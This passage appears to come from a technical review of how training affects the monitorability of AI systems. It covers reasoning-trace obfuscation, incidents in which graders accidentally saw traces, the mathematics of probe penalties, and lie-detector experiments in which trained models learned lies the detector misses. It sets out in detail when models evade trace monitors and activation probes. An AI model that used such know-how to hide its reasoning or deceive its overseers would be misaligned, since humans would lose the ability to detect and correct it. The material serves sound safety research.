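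Too much else changed between the two models to confidently attribute this to spillover at full scale, even though the graders can't see the trace and the trace gives less away. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". Stricter grading of outputs is the kind of change that would cause spillover, but the new pre-training data could also have changed how the model reasons. For example, Anwar and colleagues worked with a model that had learned from synthetic documents about monitoring to conceal its reasoning, with no reinforcement learning on its traces.

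The architecture may also have changed. Fortune (2026) covered a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which part of the reasoning never appears as natural language. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticised the original report for causing undue alarm. If some of the reasoning did move out of the text, monitorability could fall whichever grader was used. Successive flagship models also tend to differ in scale, task mix and length of training. Experiments by Xiong and colleagues show that task mix and length of training can change the score even when the grading rule stays the same.

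OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This may well be a real improvement, but if the monitor relied on traces, lower monitorability alone would reduce the number of flags.

### When graders saw traces by mistake

Graders that are meant to see only outputs can be shown traces by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that this happened in some training runs for recent models. It found the errors with a system it had built to detect them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's evidence that little harm resulted. According to that evidence, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, access to traces had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the monitorability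 score stayed fairly constant.

Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but described a possibility that this evidence can't rule out. Suppose the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected traces, or about 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake), and the grader penalises only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in the general monitorability score. Frontier training runs are so large that even this small a share might apply more training pressure than most published experiments do. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed concerning material of this kind.

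Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error also affected Opus 4.6.

These incidents make it harder to use production models as evidence on output-only grading, because some of their traces were under direct pressure during training. Redwood's reviewer nevertheless suggests that the accidents may matter less than spillover from training on outputs and supervised training on text from earlier models, which could pass on traces that are already hard to monitor. The reviewer concluded that focusing too much on keeping graders away from traces would be a mistake, since that might not be enough to keep traces monitorable.

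### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of an output penalty, researchers would train two copies of one checkpoint with the same prompts, task reward, KL penalty, response limit and number of updates, but apply the output penalty to only one. Suppose a trace monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour before training, 60% after training with the output penalty and 65% after training without it. The output penalty then accounts for 5 points of the decline and ordinary task training for the other 15. Researchers who compared only the penalised copy before and after training would attribute all 20 points to the output penalty. A third copy, with the output penalty withheld from the trace tokens, would help to separate selection from carry-over.

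Each version needs several runs, because results can vary so much that comparing one run of each would show very little. When Anwar and colleagues retrained their obfuscating coding model without a limit on how far its outputs could shift, the hacking rate averaged 10.7% over three runs, with a standard error of 7.5 points.

For code, held-out tests can identify misbehaviour independently of both the trace and the output grader. Researchers can then measure how often the trace monitor catches the remaining cases at a fixed false positive rate. Without a fixed false positive rate, the catch rate alone can make a monitor look better than it is. In the same experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining hacks but also flagged 20.1% of the honest solutions.

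Scoring only the remaining cases can make a penalty appear to cause obfuscation when it has only removed blatant misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times, 60 times blatantly and 40 times subtly, and the monitor catches 90% of the blatant cases and 30% of the subtle ones, or 66 in all. If the penalty eliminates 50 of the blatant cases, the monitor catches 21 of the remaining 50. Its catch rate has dropped from 66% to 42%, although no trace has become less revealing. The comparison should therefore use similar cases, such as traces that precede the same kind of hack on the same problem. If those traces reveal less in the penalised copy, the penalty has caused obfuscation.

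Tests that induce the behaviour with a planted hint need one more precaution, since the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show how much this can matter. Let p₁ be the rate of the target answer with the hint, p₀ the rate without it, and T the share of target answers under the hint that the monitor flags. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the share of truly hint-caused answers that the monitor catches lies between

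(T + R − 1)/R and T/R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. If the hint raises the rate from 20% to 50% and the monitor flags half of the target answers, R is 0.6 and the true catch rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. The standard sensitivity measure takes the upper limit. In one of Fu and colleagues' own tests, training raised a model's score by 12.45 points when they used the upper limit and lowered it by 6.22 when they used the lower one. If the model never gives the target answer without the hint, the two limits coincide, so the best test behaviours are ones that the model doesn't show unprompted.

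A developer could test for spillover in a production model by rerunning its training without the output penalty and comparing the results. OpenAI made a similar comparison after discovering that graders had seen GPT-5.4 Instant's traces. It reran the training and found the monitorability score unaffected.

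## What a probe penalty can and cannot change: the mathematics

A grader that reads outputs gives the same text the same score, whichever model wrote it. An activation probe's score for the same text can change during training, because it depends on the model's activations, which can change as the weights do. A probe penalty can therefore fall because the model writes different texts or because it processes the same texts differently.

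Let τ be a complete text (trace and answer), r(τ) its task reward, and s_θ(τ) the probe's score when a model with weights θ processes it. With a penalty of weight λ, the average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ) · [r(τ) − λ · s_θ(τ)]

where the sum runs over all the texts the model could write. The weights appear twice, in the probability of each text and in its score, so the gradient has two terms:

∇J = E[(r(τ) − λ · s_θ(τ)) · ∇log π_θ(τ)] − λ · E[∇s_θ(τ)]

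The first term, the text term, makes texts with a high net reward more probable. The second, the activation term, lowers the scores of the texts that the model already writes. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this result, for any loss that depends on the weights both directly and through sampling. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to probes. It calls the score "detached" if the training software drops the activation term and "attached" if the software keeps that term.

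For a linear probe, the activation term uses the score w · h + b, whose slope with respect to the activations *h* is *w*, the probe's weights. Suppose w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a lie has activations (2, 1), which score 2. If training could adjust the activations directly, a step of size 0.5 with λ = 1 would move them to (1.5, 1), and after four steps the score would be 0 while the wording of the lie stayed the same. Real training has to adjust the weights of the earlier layers instead, but *w* still gives the direction in which to push the activations.

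A probe in the loss adds the activation term directly, and it adds only that term when the texts come from a fixed dataset, as in Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a run in which the activations for harmful texts moved across a frozen probe's boundary but remained separable from those for harmless texts.

### Why a reward supplies only the text term

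In policy-gradient training, the model writes a batch of texts, the probe scores them, and the software stores each score as a plain number. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the GRPO update as an average, over the texts in a group, of ∇log π_θ multiplied by each text's advantage. The reward enters only through the advantage, and the formula does not differentiate it. Schulman and colleagues point out that this kind of estimator needs only sampled values of the reward. It therefore works even when the reward has no usable slope, as with a test that a program either passes or fails.

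The batch also lacks the information needed for the activation term. Every text in it passes through the same weights, so the probe's score varies only with the text. If the model writes the same text twice, both copies have the same activations and get the same reward, so training can't compare the rewards for processing that text in different ways. The weights change between batches, but GRPO compares each text only with the others in its group.

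Without the activation term, the update no longer follows the gradient of J. At step *k* it follows the gradient of a different quantity:

J_k(θ) = E[r(τ) − λ · s_k(τ)]

where s_k holds every text's score at its value under the current weights. After the update, the probe produces new scores and the target changes. Training can settle at a point where the text term is zero, even if a small change in the activations would still lower the penalty.

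This result holds for policy gradients, but not for every method that learns from rewards. Evolution strategies make random changes to the weights and keep the changes that score well, so they compare different ways of processing the same text. A developer who trains ten copies of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe scores makes the same kind of comparison by hand. Either procedure can favour weights that hide a lie from the probe, even though no gradient passes through the probe.

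### How activations shift anyway

Fel and colleagues stress that detaching the score doesn't freeze the model that the probe reads. Each update changes the weights, and the same weights produce both the words and the activations. After an update of size η on a text τ with advantage A, the score of some other text τ′ changes by roughly

η · A · ⟨∇s_θ(τ′), ∇log π_θ(τ)⟩

This has the same form as the carry-over from outputs to traces. The sign depends on how the model uses the direction the probe reads. If the model relies on that direction to lie, updates that make lying rarer will probably also lower the probe's score, which is a real improvement. Otherwise, the score may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to honesty.

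A shift of this kind occurred in Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), *Honesty Is a Race*, with no probe in the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which it had to say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The reward gave some credit for claiming without proof that the goal follows, so the model could bluff on puzzles where it doesn't. Honesty collapsed in ten models. In these models, a linear probe fitted before training still ranked the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores of the puzzles with no derivation had moved past the old threshold, so the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them. In the runs that ended honest, the same probe and threshold still classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly. The dishonest models' activations still carried the information, and a new threshold would have recovered most of it, but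 a developer who kept the old one would have seen probe results that matched the model's false claims.

Estimates of how far reinforcement learning moves activations depend on what researchers measure. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, compared probe directions learned before and after GRPO and found an average cosine of 0.44, or about 64 degrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a fixed set of features through 13 checkpoints and found that only about ten features changed substantially. In both studies the activations changed more in later layers, so drift might affect a probe on an early layer less, if the property can be read there at all.

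The old probe can still be useful at a large angle to the new direction. Suppose the averages of honest and deceptive texts lie four standard deviations apart along the new direction, with the same normally distributed noise in every direction. Along a probe at 64 degrees to it, the averages are still about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.90. The probe would catch far fewer deceptive texts at a strict false positive rate, but it would still be far better than guessing.

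Once the score is part of the reward, drift in the activations can change the policy. If drift lowers the scores of dishonest texts as a side effect, it also lowers the penalty on them, and later updates may make those texts more common. The text term did not select for this change in the activations, but its updates reflect the lower penalty.

### The dispute on LessWrong

In 2026, LessWrong contributors debated how much protection comes from putting the probe in the reward instead of the loss. The debate began with a paper by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), which Fel and colleagues list among recent work that uses internal features in training.

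The critic argued that people invented reinforcement learning for problems without a useful gradient, and that it finds good solutions anyway. Moving the probe from the loss to the reward would then only slow the optimisation, and the best available policy, lying without being caught, would stay the same. Slower optimisation also takes longer to remove the lies that the probe does catch, which gives the model more time to explore. The critic thought the published results looked good because the experiments had involved hardly any reinforcement learning.

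The critic also considered an excellent probe, one that misses a lie in only one of every 10,000 sampled texts. Reinforcement learning should still be able to find the lies that the probe misses, because it has taught models to solve problems in one attempt that they would hardly have solved in 10,000 attempts before that training.

Commenters replied with an argument about rotation. The layers of a Transformer communicate through a shared list of activations, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Take any invertible matrix M, multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by M, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by the inverse, M⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

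(W_read · M⁻¹) · (M · W_write) = W_read · W_write

Every layer receives the same input as before, so every text keeps exactly the same probability. Only the encoding in the stream is different. (Many models rescale the stream to a standard length before reading it. A rotation preserves length, so the argument still works for rotations, though not for every M.)

Suppose the activations for a lie are (1.73, 1) and the probe computes h₁ − 1. The lie scores 0.73, so the probe flags it. Rotating the activations by 60 degrees moves them to (0, 2) and lowers the score to −1. The probe no longer flags the lie, but the model lies as often as before and in the same words.

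We can treat the angle of rotation, φ, as a parameter that training could adjust. No text's probability depends on φ, so the slope of log π with respect to φ is zero for every text. The text term multiplies these slopes by the rewards, so it is zero whatever the rewards are. The activation term does depend on φ. In the example, the score falls by 1 per radian at the start, so a gradient through the probe would immediately start rotating the encoding. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, may add some rotation, but the probe's slope doesn't guide that rotation.

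The commenters are therefore right about the activations of a fixed text. Schulman and colleagues describe problems in which the critic would be right, because a sampled estimator and a direct one compute the same gradient and the sampled one is usually noisier. Here the two estimators compute different terms of the gradient. Longer training applies the text term for more steps, but it never adds the activation term.

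A KL penalty is of limited help for the same reason. A rotation changes no probabilities, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. If the encoding rotates for some other reason, neither the reward nor the KL penalty will reverse the rotation.

The critic has the stronger case on texts that the probe misses. The text term is enough to make such a text common once the model samples it, and short experiments can't show how often this would happen in a long run. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention that looks benign over a short run may get past its monitor over a longer one, and they leave the effect of training length to future work. A probe's accuracy before training offers limited reassurance. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a probe identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but performance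 collapsed when the same probe became part of the reward.

The two sides also used "activations" somewhat differently. The critic observed that a model's activations depend on the words it has already written, so a model can influence its own probe scores by choosing what to write. For example, it might first describe a hard-coded answer as a sensible engineering decision. This can happen when a probe is part of the reward, and the rotation argument doesn't rule it out. But it is text-level evasion, because the original model would also produce a low score on the same words.

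### An example with three texts

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with an honest text, a dishonest text that the probe flags, or a dishonest text that the probe misses. With a penalty weight of 1, the net rewards are as follows.

| Text | Task reward | Probe score | Net reward | Share under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Dishonest, flagged | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 39% |
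| Dishonest, unflagged | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1% |

As intended, the penalty lowers the flagged text's net reward below the honest text's, but the unflagged text's net reward is twice the honest text's. With a KL penalty of weight β, each text's best share is again proportional to its reference share times e^(net reward / β). This assumes fixed activations, so the probe scores don't change.

| KL coefficient β | Honest | Dishonest, flagged | Dishonest, unflagged | All dishonest texts if there were no probe penalty |
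|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.7% | 25.6% | 2.7% | 64.4% |
| 0.1 | 51.5% | 1.7% | 46.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | under 0.01% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.5 the penalty works quite well. It cuts the total share of dishonest texts from 64% to 28%, and the unflagged text stays at about 3%. At β = 0.1 the penalty still halves the dishonesty, but the probe misses almost all of what remains. At β = 0.05 it does little except change the kind of dishonesty. A developer who looked only at the flags would see them fall from 39% of texts to nearly zero and might conclude that the smallest β had worked best.

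The ratio of unflagged to honest texts is

(0.01 / 0.60) · e^(0.4/β)

so the unflagged text overtakes the honest one when β drops below about 0.098. If the unflagged text were a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, this would happen at about 0.046. Rarity affects the threshold only through a logarithm, so making the unflagged text a hundred times rarer only about halves the β at which it takes over. This supports the critic's view of the one-in-10,000 probe, at least for the optimum.

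Whether a real run gets near the optimum depends on how often it samples the unflagged text. If that text makes up 1% of samples, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one. At one in 10,000, only 0.16% do, but that is still about 160 groups in every 100,000. GRPO then reinforces the unflagged text strongly. In a group with one unflagged text and 15 honest ones, the unflagged text gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest text gets −0.26. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, these advantages would be the same if the unflagged text's reward were only 0.01 higher than the others'.

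Raising the penalty weight λ can reverse the order of the rewards. The honest text earns 0.5 − 0.1λ and the unflagged one 1 − 0.2λ, so honesty pays more only if

0.1λ > 0.5, or λ > 5

The honest text overtakes the flagged text at λ = 0.625, but it doesn't overtake the unflagged text until λ = 5. Between these values, lying scores worse than honesty if the probe flags it and better if the probe misses it. A weight below 5 can still help when combined with the KL penalty. With λ = 3 and β = 0.1, the unflagged text ends at about 11% instead of 47%.

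In general, λ must exceed the extra task reward from dishonesty divided by the gap in probe scores between the dishonest text and the honest text. Here that is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If the unflagged text scored 0.1, the same as the honest text, the gap would be zero and no penalty weight would be large enough.

A very large weight can favour refusal over honest work. Suppose the model can also refuse, which earns no task reward and scores 0.05 on the probe. The refusal's net reward is −0.05λ, which is higher than the honest text's when λ is above 10. In this example, only weights between 5 and 10 give honest work the highest net reward, and a developer would have no simple way to find that range without knowing the probe score of a text that the model rarely writes.

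### Scoring the text on a frozen copy

A developer can also run each text through a frozen copy of the original model and probe the copy's activations, as Prasad and colleagues did. The score s_θ(τ) then becomes s₀(τ), where 0 stands for the original weights. Because s₀(τ) does not depend on θ, the activation term disappears, leaving only the text term in the gradient.

Drift in the trained model therefore can't lower the penalty. Suppose that in the three-text example, at β = 0.1, the encoding shifts and the flagged lie scores 0.4 on the current model instead of 0.9. If the penalty used that score, the lie's net reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and its best share would rise from 1.7% to 72%. The same words still score 0.9 on the frozen copy, so the share stays at 1.7%. The trained model's activations may drift as far as before, but the drift no longer increases its reward.

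The extra computation can be small. A KL penalty already requires running a reference model on each text, and if that reference is the original model, the same forward pass produces the activations. Reusing the pass doesn't work if the developer replaces the reference during training, as DeepSeek did, because the reference would then drift too.

Freezing the copy does not change the unflagged text's score of 0.2, which depends on what the text contains and is the same under the original model. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* suggests why such texts might be easy to find. It tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as passages of the reasoning trace. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points across settings. The researchers removed those tokens themselves, but a model could learn to leave them out if doing so raised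 its reward.

Texts can also go wrong in ways other than evasion. In long runs that Fel and colleagues scored on a frozen copy, answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. They conclude that developers must assess the quality of behaviour separately from whether the probe still works.

With a frozen copy, the probe is in effect a text grader, but not an output-only one. If it reads activations from the trace, its score puts direct pressure on the trace. Even if it reads only the answer's tokens, their activations depend on the trace that came before. For an output-only penalty, the optimum leaves the mix of traces before any given output unchanged. For a probe penalty it becomes

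π*(z | y) ∝ π_ref(z | y) · e^(−λ · s₀(z, y) / β)

Suppose that before training, two traces are equally likely to precede the same tampered output. One spells out the plan and scores 0.9, while the other uses euphemisms and scores 0.4. After training with λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the explicit trace precedes only 0.7% of these outputs. The outputs are just as bad, but a trace monitor now has much less evidence to work with. A developer who wants to keep traces monitorable therefore can't assume that a penalty on activations won't affect them.

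Probing a frozen copy also loses part of the advantage of probes. The copy processes only the prompt and the trained model's output, so it has no access to anything the trained model has since learned but does not state in that output. If the trained model has learned that a test suite ignores one file, the frozen copy may process an edit to that file as ordinary work, while a probe on the trained model might still detect that the edit is a cheat.

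Running the probe on both models separates the two kinds of evasion. Suppose dishonest answers scored 0.9 on average before training, and the new dishonest answers average 0.3 on the trained model and 0.7 on the frozen copy. The change in the text accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 drop, because the score falls by that much on the frozen copy, whose weights are unchanged. The other 0.4 comes from the change in how the model processes the text.

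## Experiments in which probes label the preference data

A developer can use the probe only to label data. The probe scores each text once, before preference training starts, and training uses only the resulting preferences, so no gradient passes through the probe and changes in the trained model's activations can't alter the labels. If training still teaches the model to evade the probe, it does so by changing what the model writes.

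### A lie detector that guides labellers

Cundy and Gleave tested this approach on lying, with a scheme called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Cheap labellers can be fooled into preferring a plausible lie to the truth, and experts who would catch the lie cost too much to check every answer. The developer therefore pays experts to label a small sample, trains a lie detector on it, and runs the detector on the remaining data. Experts review the answers it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.

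The experiments used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with commercial language models. Each example gives an AI assistant some background facts, including a sensitive one, and a question from a user. In one, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks the app about rumours of a problem. Every question comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one, where a reply counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it.

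The detector was a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applied to the last token of the reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, kept another 5% for evaluation, and used the remaining 58,500 pairs for preference training. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. They could vary the true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8% by moving the threshold, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful replies.

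A formula stood in for the labellers. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1, and the chance that the labeller preferred the lie was

e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

The labeller therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, apparently by mistake. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up that Cundy and Gleave co-authored, give 12% for the same rewards.)

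Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies to get a reference model. They then either ran DPO on the pairs, or trained a reward model on them and ran GRPO against it. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's new answers were deceptive, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own labels in 91 of 100 cases.

### What a lie earns

Let *t* be the detector's true positive rate. A lie drawn at random from the dataset earns −1 with probability *t* and 2 otherwise, so on average it earns

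−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the truth's reward of 1 only if *t* is below one third. (The break-even point is 38% if we count how often labellers prefer the lie instead of averaging rewards.) So a model that told lies like those in the dataset, without favouring the ones the detector misses, would do better by being honest against any reasonable detector.

The same formula shows why a developer might want a detector. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies, and a cheap detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. Training the detector and reviewing its flags would take 18,000 expert labels. If the experts instead labelled 18,000 randomly chosen answers, they would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 0.45 = 1.55, more than the reward for a truthful answer. With the detector, the average reward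 for a lie is −0.4.

But a policy trained with GRPO doesn't have to lie at random. Suppose the reward model can recognise some type of lie that the detector misses with probability *q*. If the reward model predicts the average reward for that type, the prediction is

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is above 1 when *q* exceeds two thirds. At a true positive rate of 70%, the detector misses 30% of all lies, so lying pays if the policy can find a type that the detector misses a little over twice as often as average. The table shows how this requirement changes with the detector.

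| True positive rate | Average reward of a random lie (truth earns 1) | Pairs in which labellers prefer the lie | Undetected lies in 58,500 pairs | Miss rate at which a type of lie pays, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.10 | 55% | 40,950 | 0.95 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 43% | 29,250 | 1.3 times |
| 70% | −0.10 | 30% | 17,550 | 2.2 times |
| 90% | −0.70 | 18% | 5,850 | 6.7 times |
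| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 585 | 67 times |

A better detector makes it harder for the policy to find lies that go undetected, and it leaves the reward model fewer examples of them to learn from. The incentive to lie remains, because an undetected lie earns a reward of 2 in every row. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under their rewards is still to lie without being caught.

### Deception under GRPO and DPO

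Models trained with GRPO were honest when the detector was accurate but very dishonest when it was weaker. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, compared with 22% for the original Llama model. With a detector that caught 57%, 93% were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave report an abrupt change, with deception rates above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, although elsewhere in the paper they put the turning point nearer 70% or 60%. All three turning points are well above one third, so the average reward of a lie is a poor guide to what GRPO will do.

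DPO behaved quite differently with the same prompts and preferences. Its deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse. At a true positive rate of 82%, 15% of the DPO model's answers were deceptive, while labellers preferred the lie in about 23% of the pairs. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns how often labellers prefer lies in general, but largely fails to learn which lies get past the detector.

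Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model directly on the true rewards, to simulate one that learns more from the same data. With this reward model, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest policy. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model identified as lies rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubted that the increase in lies identified by the reward model could fully explain the increase in deception.

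The cut-off at two thirds offers a possible explanation. GRPO responds to the ranking of the answers it samples. The policy becomes more honest if the reward model scores every type of lie slightly below the truth, but if even one common type scores slightly above, the policy can move most of its answers to that type. A modest improvement in the reward model could therefore change the policy a great deal, though nobody has tested whether this happened here.

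### On-policy and off-policy training

Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the two algorithms mainly to exploration. The DPO data held one pre-written lie for each question, so the model had only a single pair from which to learn whether labellers disliked that lie because it was false, because of its wording, or for some reason specific to the question. Under GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, about 150,000 in total. The reward model scored every answer, so when several were lies about the same facts, training could make the best-scoring ones more common.

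In theory both algorithms optimise the same KL-penalised objective, so with unlimited data covering every possible text, they should produce the same policy. Any difference must come from the limited data or from how the algorithms use it. The GRPO model trained against the 57% detector gave answers whose detector scores were distributed differently from those of both the truthful and the deceptive replies in the dataset. This fits the exploration account well, because it suggests that the model had found new kinds of answer and was not simply reproducing lies from the training data.

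The possibility that DPO just changed the model less is harder to rule out. Cundy and Gleave held the KL coefficient β fixed as they varied the detector, but models trained with the same coefficient can still move different distances from their reference. It would be fairer to train both models to the same KL divergence and then compare how much they lied. If the DPO model still lied less, exploration would be the likelier cause.

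"On-policy" can also describe the texts that labellers compare, regardless of the training algorithm used afterwards. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied whether the data was on-policy in this sense, but always finished with on-policy reinforcement learning. They had the model being trained write its own truthful and deceptive replies, usually by instructing it to deceive, and used these for the detector, for the preference data, or for both. The source of the data made little difference to undetected deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but in an 8-billion-parameter one, preference data written by the model itself led to more undetected deception.

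The false positive rate depended more on whether the detector was trained on replies from the same model it was applied to. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on other models' replies and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter model's own, it flagged over half of the truthful replies at high true positive rates. A developer who switches to the model's own answers for preference training therefore also needs labelled lies from that model to train the detector, and a model that rarely lies may produce few unprompted.

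### The KL coefficient

Cundy and Gleave varied β under GRPO with two detector settings. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, changing β had a much smaller effect, probably because the preference data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common.

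A small β also made the answers obviously worse. At 0.001, every answer followed the same template, with details from the question filled in. At the default of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so natural-sounding text is not evidence that training has avoided evasion.

With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 10% even at very small values of β. Cundy and Gleave take this as further evidence that an algorithm with little exploration is safer. However, they report this test only for a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and with that detector β mattered much less for GRPO too. We therefore can't tell from these results how DPO would behave with both a weak detector and a weak KL penalty.

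The KL penalty helped because it held the model close to a fairly honest reference. In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues used regression to compare two predictors of how often a trained model told undetected lies: how strongly its reward model preferred such lies to honest answers, and how often the reference model already told them. The two had effects of similar size in most of their experiments. The analysis is observational, so a third factor such as model size could affect both. Still, the result is what one would expect if a KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits, good or bad.

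### What the detector could still catch

Nearly all of the dishonest GRPO model's answers scored below the threshold used in labelling, so by that standard the model had evaded the detector. But many still scored much higher than truthful answers to the same prompts. Cundy and Gleave point out that a lower threshold could still catch these lies, but with more false positives.

Whether a lower threshold is acceptable depends on how often the model lies. If 93% of answers are lies, it can't produce many false alarms, because there are few truthful answers to flag. The DPO model's scores were also higher than those of the dataset's truthful replies, but 85% of its answers were true, so lowering the threshold would mostly flag honest answers. A general rise in scores is a warning, but it doesn't show how often the model lies, so a developer who doesn't know this would need trusted labels for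 at least a sample of answers.

Cundy and Gleave computed these scores on the original model, so the GRPO model's lies must score low because of their text. Some of the detector's weaknesses were already visible before training. It correctly scored a lie in casual language, in Russian and in verse, but it gave only 0.07 to a lie that the researchers wrote by hand to resemble truthful replies. The dataset's own lie about the same facts scored more than 0.999.

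Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether retraining the detector on the trained models' activations would help it catch lies that the original detector missed. The rates of undetected deception changed no more than they did between repeated runs, so retraining gave no clear advantage in this setting.

### Larger models and other detectors

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They thought size could help because larger models gave more accurate detectors, with AUROC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But it could also hurt, because a larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn what undetected lies look like.

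The follow-up extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the KL coefficient during training so that every model ended about equally far from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline with size was robust in the Llama family for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, but the Qwen results were noisier.

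Cundy and Gleave had predicted two effects, and both occurred. Detectors generally improved with size, and at true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models also favoured undetected lies more strongly. The second effect did not make larger models more deceptive, and Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is because the larger reference models lied less to begin with. If so, the favourable trend depends on large models being fairly honest before this training starts, and it might not hold for a large model that already lies often.

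A detector that catches 99% of the pre-written lies in the dataset can still leave an undetected deception rate of 14%, since the lies that models write themselves may look different. For the larger models, reinforcement learning with an accurate detector brought undetected deception below the reference model's level, so the remaining lies need not result from learned evasion.

Detectors trained on other datasets kept undetected deception about as low, but flagged far more honest answers as deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues report the following false positive rates on DolusChat at a true positive rate of 90%.

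| Model | Detector trained on DolusChat | Detector trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

In the standard scheme, a false positive only wastes an expert's time. It matters more in a cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, in which no expert reviews the flagged answers and all of them get a reward of −1, whether or not they are lies. For 60,000 pairs and a detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, this saves 48,600 expert labels. If *f* is the false positive rate, a truthful answer now earns 1 − 2f on average, so a random lie beats it when

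t < (1 + 2f) / 3

The break-even point is 34% when *f* is 1%, almost the same as before, and 67% when *f* is 50%. False positives also give the model an incentive to make truthful answers less likely to trigger the detector, since those answers get a higher reward when they aren't flagged.

Results for this variant are mixed. Cundy and Gleave found that policies were mostly honest when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but more deceptive above 90%, where false positives became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the variant matched the standard scheme when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception. It continued to work even with a transferred detector that flagged up to about half of the truthful replies.

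All these results come from one artificial task. The simulated labellers follow a fixed formula, every comparison is between a truth and a lie, and the evidence of each lie is in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that in such a setting a monitor that reads only the text will do better than a probe. Neither study used reasoning models, so we don't know whether preferences labelled by a probe would also affect the reasoning trace.

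### Labels from toxicity probes

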